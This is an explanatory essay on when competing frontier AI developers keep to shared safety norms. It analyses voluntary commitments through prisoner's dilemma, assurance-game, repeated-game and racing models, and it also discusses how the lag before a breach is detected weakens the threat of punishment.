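# When competing AI developers keep to shared safety norms, and how to tell whether a rival wants to overturn them

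## The shared norms, the rivals and two ways to picture their problem

Frontier developers are companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers, staff and capital. Since 2023 most of them have also professed much the same safety standards, which call for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, publishing the results, allowing outside scrutiny and holding back models that fail. These are shared safety norms, meaning standards that several developers profess and expect of each other whether or not the law requires them. They rest mostly on voluntary promises. Game theory can explain a good deal about what makes rivals keep such norms when they could gain by breaking them. Most of the thinking on how to tell a rival that accepts the norms from one that means to overturn them comes from the study of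 states.

### The rivals

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores AI models on a common set of tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Among models whose weights (trained parameters) anyone could already download, the best came from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Both scored 32.

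Meta, Alibaba and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also belong on the list. Who is ahead depends partly on the measure. The weekly chart in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. At the end of November, Google held the first three places and Meta the fourth.

### What they profess

Five practices recur in what these companies promise:

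- Capability tests before release. The developer checks whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.
- A published safety framework with thresholds, in which the developer names the levels of risk it would regard as intolerable and what it will do if a model comes near them.
- System cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, its limits and the results of its safety tests.
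- Outside testing, by independent evaluators or government bodies.
- Incident disclosure: telling the public when safeguards have failed or a model has acted outside its limits.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which include capability tests, outside red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and public reports on new models. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet in a database of AI policy documents, lists the first seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

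The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added safety frameworks and risk thresholds to the shared norms. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments and names the sixteen original signatories. They include the most demanding of the shared norms, a promise that a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds it has set.

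The commitments have gaps. The White House commitments about particular models, such as the promises of tests and public reports, applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The general promises, such as the one on sharing information, had no such limit. The Seoul text also covers models that only match the most advanced ones. Neither document plainly requires companies to report their own incidents. The closest provision is a promise to work toward sharing information, which in the White House version covers dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Incident disclosure therefore depends more on practice and expectation than the other four norms do. The list of signatories is also incomplete. xAI and Zhipu were among the sixteen at Seoul, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul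 Summit 2024* (2024) page records that further organisations had joined by February 2025. Signatories therefore also have to consider whether non-signatories will match their restraint.

### Norm, promise and law

A promise is a commitment one company makes in specific words on a specific date, and the company can usually amend it. A norm is what developers expect of each other. It can be recognized because a breach draws criticism, or at least an excuse from the developer responsible. A law differs from both because a state imposes it on companies that never agreed to it and enforces it with courts and penalties.

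The same practice can be a promise, a norm and a law at different times. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. At that point, these were two promises. They would become a norm once other developers expected such access of each other and held it against a company that refused, and a law if a legislature required it.

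Under the White House text, the companies meant their promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul text lets each company change its approach if it explains the change publicly. A developer can therefore loosen its promise without breaking it, while its rivals still expect the old conduct. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the "Dumfries House Principles", but that it was unclear whether these were binding. LaCasse also reported that nobody knew what would happen to companies that missed the deadlines under the White House accord of September.

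### What counts as stable

A shared safety norm is stable if developers keep following it when they would benefit from breaking it, when something unexpected happens, and when the lead passes from one company to another. A developer may be tempted to break the norm, for example, when its finished model has failed a safety check and a competitor is a month behind. Unexpected events include a leap in capability, a serious accident, or the arrival of a strong new competitor that never agreed to the norm.

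A change of leader matters because delay hurts some companies more than others. A company with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to do more testing, but may be less willing to once it has fallen behind. The lead changes often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three big American developers released new flagship models within ten days that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described this as the frontier changing hands "again".

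Years of good conduct may therefore prove little if keeping the norm never required much sacrifice. A stable norm may also be a poor one, since developers could keep faithfully to tests that are too weak to catch anything.

### Why restraint is costly

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the standard account of the pressure on these norms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Safety work takes money and time, and if the first company to market gains the most, time matters more when a rival is close. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, their positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are more dangerous.

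The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may be small. A follower can learn from the leader's research and enter a better-understood market. Their remedy also does not require rivals to stop competing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, says that developers cooperate by taking proper precautions and may compete as hard as they like on everything else.

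In each of two simple games, two developers choose separately between restraint and racing. Restraint means keeping the shared norms even if that causes delay, and racing means developing at full speed regardless of safety. Each number is how much a developer values an outcome.

| This developer | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| races | restrains itself | 5 | 3 |
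| restrains itself | restrains itself | 3 | 4 |
| races | races | 1 | 2 |
| restrains itself | races | 0 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column mean anything.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

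The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If a developer's rival holds back, the developer gets a higher payoff from holding back too (4) than from racing (3), perhaps because it fears that an accident would ruin the whole industry, including itself. If the rival races, the developer does better by racing (2) than by holding back (0). Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, since neither developer gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

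### Enforcement or trust

The difference shows up when a developer is unsure what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Askell and colleagues compare the expected values of the two choices, and the same test can be applied to the table. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint therefore has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than two thirds. If *p* is one half, the developer races, and so does a rival with the same payoffs and doubts, although both want joint restraint most.

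Outside evaluators, published test results and early warnings can all raise *p* above that threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma they don't help by themselves, because restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is larger at every value of *p*. Trust even makes the problem slightly worse. The gain from racing is 1 + *p*, so the surer a developer is that its rival will hold back, the more it gains by racing. This applies to a single round of play. When developers deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make the dilemma more like a stag hunt.

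Solving the single-round dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 on racing, whether a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers, makes restraint the better choice against any rival. OpenAI's 2019 summary gives the example of electronics manufacturers, who had to give up lead solder in order to sell in the European Union. After that, no firm had much to fear from a competitor that kept using it.

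Penalties also help in the assurance game, or stag hunt, and they can be smaller. A penalty of 1 lowers the required confidence from two thirds to one third. Askell and colleagues call this game the easier problem because whatever solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, but not the reverse. If a government mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, it will arrange meetings and transparency reports, and the companies will race anyway. The opposite mistake does less harm, though it may mean waiting years for a law when good information would have been enough.

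The literature does not settle which game the developers are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. But the researchers also found that 604 strategic risks from a large catalogue fitted about three games each on average. They had a language model do the matching and told it to be inclusive, so the average is partly a result of the method. The ambiguity is still real, because delaying a release is both a safe practice and a move in a capability race.

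In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News reported, but this does not show which game their companies are in. Players in both games prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so a player in either could sincerely say it. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back, which the leaders' general statements do not address. Amodei addressed this more directly when he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He was discussing limits between countries, but if the same is true of companies, their payoffs are closer to those of the assurance game.

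The two developers may also have different payoffs. If one has assurance payoffs and the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the second will race, and the first will foresee this and race too. An observer will see two companies behaving identically for different reasons. So a developer that is willing to hold back has to judge its rival's type, meaning the hidden preferences behind its conduct.

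### Satisfied and dissatisfied rivals

Scholars of international politics ask the related but broader question of whether a state accepts the existing order. A status-quo actor is satisfied with the existing rules and, on a stricter definition, with its own position under them. A revisionist actor wants to change the rules, its position, or both. Neither label implies that an actor is good or bad, and neither corresponds exactly to one of the two games. A developer that supports the norms may still race out of fear, and one that campaigns for stricter tests is, strictly speaking, a revisionist. Observers may also disagree about which label fits. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They may see this as strengthening the norms, while a competitor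 outside the group may see three rivals writing the rules.

The comparison between companies and states is limited because states have no authority above them, whereas a legislature can regulate a developer and people harmed by its products can sue it. Both threats make racing less worthwhile. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that these threats were strong enough in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the very largest disasters. They also compared two schemes of industry self-regulation. The American nuclear operators' inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator with real sanctions.

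A company can also change hands, leaving the new owner with promises it didn't make. xAI signed at Seoul in its own name, but when officials met the signatories of the White House accord in December 2026, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed SpaceX instead. Investors add further pressure. ABC News described Anthropic and OpenAI as heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

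AI developers also depend heavily on staff who are free to leave for a rival or go to the press, whereas governments seldom lose a weapons programme because the engineers resign. The leaders' statements of September 2026 came after an Anthropic researcher quit with a public warning about the dangers of the technology, though that sequence does not prove that the resignation influenced the leaders.

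These differences are smaller between developers in different countries. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues point out, so strict rules in one country may only lead governments to compete for them. No common authority governs American and Chinese developers, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. The comparison with states therefore fits Anthropic and DeepSeek much better than it fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which answer to the same courts and hire from the same pool of people.

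## When self-interested rivals restrain themselves

The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section lasted a single round. Real developers face the same choice with every new model, and if one breaks a shared norm, its rivals may start racing within months. Repetition can therefore make restraint worthwhile even for companies that care only about profit.

### When the game repeats

Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table. Both apply a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes in the next round and δ² if it comes a round later. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they show restraint until they observe any breach and then race in every later round.

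A developer that keeps to restraint gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A developer that breaches gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer that breaches the norms gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one, so the losses just cancel the gain. The threat to race after a breach is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, racing from the first round onwards is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its own conduct alone, so patience makes joint restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

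Ordinary interest rates hardly affect the condition, since at 3 percent a year a payoff a month away keeps 99.75 percent of its value. But the discount factor also covers the chance that there will be no next round, and that chance could be large. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI progress comes in sudden leaps, developers are closer to playing a one-shot game. A developer that thinks its next model will probably settle the contest has little reason to fear later retaliation.

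Askell and colleagues also name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to the payoffs in the table:

- High trust: each developer is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: joint restraint is worth more (the 3).
- Low exposure: holding back alone costs less (the 0).
- Low advantage: racing against a restrained rival gains less (the 5).
- Shared downside: joint racing is worse (the 1).

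Changing the payoffs changes how patient the developers have to be. If fines or lost customers cut the reward for a breach from 5 to 4, the required discount factor falls from a half to a third. Raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4 instead lowers it to a quarter. The payoff of 0 for holding back alone is not in the condition, because two developers that follow the grim trigger never reach that outcome, but it matters again once a rival can race unseen for a while. Trust is not in the condition either, but it determines which of the two equilibria the developers end up in.

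An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed how the wish to finish first can lead teams to give up safety. Askell and colleagues report that the leading team in this model takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. Enmity towards a rival also makes matters worse, because the team then minds losing to that rival more.

The model's most surprising result was that danger grows as teams learn more about their own progress and that of others. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubted the part about a team's own progress, since leaders who came to believe their work was close to catastrophe might spend much more on safety. The result also depends on teams making one decision and never revising it. They can use what they learn to judge when cutting safety could win the race, but not to retaliate against a rival's breach, as they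 could in a repeated game.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

In the repeated game, every round is the same, so the danger does not grow as the developers race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds growing danger to the model. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

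There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which may rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the risk immediately, because the capability a firm already has stays risky until safety catches up.

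Until then, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, progress by both raises the profits of both. The firms discount the future at rate *r*, pay nothing for development, and ignore harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of that harm.

The comparison is between racing forever and pacing, in which firms that are level on the safety threshold both advance at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. In the simplest case the hazard is the same at every distance above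 the threshold, and the effective hazard is that number, λ. Measured per unit of initial profit, the two outcomes for firms that start level on the threshold are then worth

joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Each denominator is the discount rate minus the growth rate of profits, and the denominator for racing also adds the hazard λ. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). This lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to *g*.

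The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone. It is higher than the lower cutoff because a firm that slows alone doesn't benefit from its rival slowing too. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Hazard | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | racing or pacing |
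| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.3125 | pacing only |

The last column covers only these two strategies, and other patterns of conduct may also be stable.

### Why low risk defeats restraint

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so they would not choose joint pacing even if they could sign an enforceable contract. Threatening to race in retaliation would not deter either firm, because both already prefer that outcome to joint pacing. A firm that starts level with its rival and races is always at the frontier, so the rival can't add to the danger it faces or hold it below the racing payoff.

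Whether the firms hold back depends on how large they believe the risk is. If the true hazard were 1.2 but both believed it was 0.3, they would race, though they would have held back had they known the true figure. Evidence of danger can therefore encourage restraint more than any promise. But a firm that learns the danger is smaller than it feared has good reason to speed up. A risk that is low for the firms may still be unacceptable for the public, since a firm can lose no more than its own future profits.

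### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but each still does best by racing if the other races. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has a small lead and is exactly at the safety threshold, using a hazard that rises with distance and has an effective value of 0.9. Suppose the leader slows to the pace of safety until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader gains a short safe interval but loses its lead. Its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately.

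If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. The rival also has a reason to catch up quickly, because the longer it takes, the less attractive waiting becomes for the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, the threat to race permanently if the other firm stops pacing, can sustain permanent pacing. This works as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The firms don't need a court to enforce the bargain, but both need to believe that it is in force. Agreements and public statements could therefore matter a great deal in this middle region, provided that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to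 sustain.

Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing briefly, even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids (1.2) is greater than the growth it gives up (1.0).

### Faster safety work, patience and timing

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 moves from the racing-only region into the middle one. Pacing is then worth 0.455, while racing is still worth 0.435. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that some risks are low enough to allow a race even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

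Patience has a different effect here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs, because racing adds growth and danger at steady rates from the start. Patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, since a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of the race.

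Under certain conditions, patient firms can also cooperate by taking turns at risky development, with each accepting its rival's turn in return for its own. Both earn more this way than by pacing, but the danger is greater, so cooperation between developers does not guarantee safety.

If two firms are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only up to about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance the firms cover in about an eighth of a unit of time if both race. Beyond that distance, both prefer to race indefinitely. The exact figure doesn't apply to real companies, but the pattern suggests that an agreement to slow down is easier to reach before capability has run far ahead of safety.

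### Which game the hazard creates

The first section left open whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula suggests that this may depend on the hazard. Suppose two level firms had to choose once between pacing and racing and could never respond to each other. At a hazard of 0.9, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing against a rival that paces would be worth 0.417, more than the 0.400 from joint pacing, while pacing against a rival that races would be worth only 0.256.

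At a hazard of 1.2, the payoff from racing against a pacing rival falls to 0.370, so each firm would rather pace if the other did. But a firm that paces while its rival races gets 0.238, less than the 0.3125 it would get if both raced, which makes this an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms do better if both race than if both pace, so there is no dilemma. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore also disagree about which game they are playing. The ability to respond to a breach changes the middle case most, because a rival that sees the breach and races in turn cuts the violator's payoff from 0.417 to 0.345.

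*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds three similar zones in a model where each developer either always acts safely or always acts unsafely. Safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it ends in a disaster in which the risk-taker loses everything it has won. The zones apply to a short race, in which the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way.

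In units of the prize per round, two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and expect (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each, so both do better by being safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*)*s*, and leaves its rival with nothing. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the unsafe strategy does better when *p* is less than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

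If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds for the probability of disaster are about 0.33 and 0.78. Unsafe development is better for the developers both individually and collectively below 0.33, and safe development is better in both respects above 0.78. In the dilemma zone between them, safe development is collectively better, but developers who copy their more successful rivals mostly end up developing unsafely. At a disaster probability of 0.5, for instance, the four payoffs are 0.75, 0.5, 0.375 and 0, in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

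Han and colleagues conclude that punishing all risky conduct can do harm, because it also suppresses innovation in the low-risk zone. To punish it only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed of development in advance. They propose instead to penalise only developers that break a promise to act safely. However, their "collective" includes only the developers, so the payoffs leave out bystanders harmed in a disaster. Counting that harm would shrink the zone in which risk-taking is acceptable.

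### More than two developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. Reaching the end of takeoff sooner improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

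Gan calculates how much hazard an extra month of delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, this hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, *r*, because nobody's chance of winning changes. For a developer deciding alone, the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is *N* times as large as under a common rule because one developer's delay removes only 1/*N* of the hazard that a delay by everyone would. The second is the value of the winning chances that an earlier arrival takes from the other developers.

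With three developers and Gan's baseline figures, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month when the developers race and 0.25 percent under a common rule. Racing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and sets κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast, but it is not evidence that they do. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. The common rule also nearly halts capability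 research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. A rule that could delay arrival by no more than a year would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

More developers make the race harder to slow. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Those figures assume that an extra developer does not by itself add to the industry's total hazard. If each developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

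Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Mergers can therefore improve welfare. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes the race more dangerous depends on the size of the market. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, explains that when there are few firms, more resources may leave each with room to invest in safety too.

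### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

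Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the algebra of a related model by Tan (2025). Let *V* be the value of success, *q* the probability that deployment is safe, *D* the loss in a disaster, *I* the leader's cost and *S* the follower's share of the value. The leader expects (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the value of *V* at which firms start to race.

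Suppose that *I* = 1, *S* = 0.2, *q* = 0.8 and *D* = 5. Leading is then better than following once *V* passes about 2.1, but the leader does not expect to break even until *V* reaches about 3.1, so firms race at an expected loss when *V* is between those values.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which greater danger favours restraint. The models differ in what a firm believes its restraint can change. In Tan's model, if one firm holds back, another will deploy the system with the same chance of disaster, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint can keep the frontier from becoming dangerous. A developer that is certain its rivals will press on has no safety reason to slow down, however great it thinks the danger is. Warnings about the size of the danger may then have little effect unless developers also believe that slowing down would reduce it.

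Economists also disagree about what one company's restraint can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three developers adopts the almost complete halt that the common rule requires, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. A smaller concession may make rivals speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Both models allow for some benefit from acting alone, but Gan's gives little reason to expect one careful company to change the whole industry's behaviour.

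### Audits that improve safety but not restraint

Gan models what happens when developers do more safety work, which a model where they choose only their speed can't show. When every developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, as they might under effective audits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the developers also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remains. If they did the same safety work under a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

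Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. In Gan's model, a 25 percent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their old speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which asks for controls and audits, will not slow the race because it does not reduce what each developer can gain from speed.

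Even so, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 21 percentage points would be a great achievement for an audit. Gan's result applies to audits that improve safety work but have no power to stop anything and don't change the timetable. An audit would affect speed directly if its findings triggered the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Gan's, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. A developer that keeps level with a fast-moving safety threshold can still move fast, so it gives up less by showing restraint. In Gan's model, better safety research removes some of the danger whatever the developers do, so they gain less from waiting. Both effects could operate in practice. Safety work helps restraint most when developers tie their own speed to its progress.

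### Where the assumptions matter

Fudenberg and Koh's main results assume that both firms have the same profit parameters. Suppose instead that, at a hazard of 0.9, one firm has an α of 3, perhaps because its customers care more about having the newest model. It would then value racing at 0.526 and pacing at 0.500, while its rival still preferred pacing. A grim trigger sustains permanent pacing only if it is worthwhile for each firm, so this firm's preference for racing would rule it out for both.

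The safety threshold in their model also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, even when both have paused. In practice, developers fund much of the safety research and do it on their own models, so pausing capability work might slow that research too. This could remove the case for restraint. In Gan's calibration, if safety research added no knowledge during the takeoff, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

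Kapelko instead lets the speed of safety research depend on funding. A broker would arrange for developers to share resources, and its fee would pay for the research. But Kapelko warns that this would backfire if enough of the supposed safety research also improved capability.

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree about it, but real estimates differ widely. Gan cites 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff, 25 percent from a forecasting group for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but they differ enough to put developers on different sides of a cutoff. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom for this kind of reason. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that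 believes the hazard is 1.2 then does better by racing too (0.3125) than by pacing alone (0.238), because its own restraint no longer keeps the frontier safe.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that no other firm enters the race. A third firm that raced while the first two paced themselves would bring back the danger they had slowed down to avoid, and take business from them. A firm far behind poses no such risk at first, because the danger depends only on the most advanced capability. But the leaders' pacing lets it catch up, and the arrangement then lasts only if the newcomer also paces itself. A bargain between Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore hold for as long as companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek remained well behind.

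## How quickly a breach is seen

The threat to race after a breach does not deter a developer that expects its breach to stay secret. In the previous section's repeated game, each developer learns what its rival did as soon as the round ends. But real developers build and use new models internally for weeks or months before the public hears of them. The time between a breach and when rivals can see it is called the detection lag. A long lag can lead developers to break norms they would otherwise keep.

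### What a late punishment is worth

Suppose that, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before, a breach comes to light only after *k* rounds. The violator gets 5 in each of those rounds, because its rival is still holding back, and 1 in every later round. A developer that keeps to restraint gets 3 throughout. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ),

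which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the lag can be six rounds at most, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.8 the limit is three rounds, and at 0.99 it is 68.

Delay in detecting a breach weakens the threat of punishment because the violator gets the higher payoff for longer and the loss comes later. The developers cannot compensate by punishing harder, since permanent racing is already the worst they can do to each other in this game. A court could impose a harsher penalty, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and a lag of twelve rounds, the fine on discovery would have to be about 31 to make restraint worthwhile again, which is more than a developer earns in ten rounds of restraint.

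A developer that trusts the wrong rival also loses more when the lag is long. At a discount factor of 0.9, joint racing is worth 10 in total. A developer that holds back for six rounds while its rival races in secret, then races too, gets 5.3. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its rival is following the grim trigger or has been racing in secret from the start. If it will find out after one round, holding back is the better choice as long as it thinks the rival is at least 6 percent likely to be following the grim trigger. That threshold rises to 23 percent with a lag of three rounds and 79 percent with six. At the six-round limit, restraint is therefore still an equilibrium, but only developers that already trust each other a good deal will risk it.

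### Models that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their model of two firms that either race or keep pace with a rising safety threshold. Each firm keeps its newest system internal for a fixed time *L* before releasing it. Until release, the system earns no profit, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. Both firms follow a grim trigger, but each can react only to what it has seen of the other.

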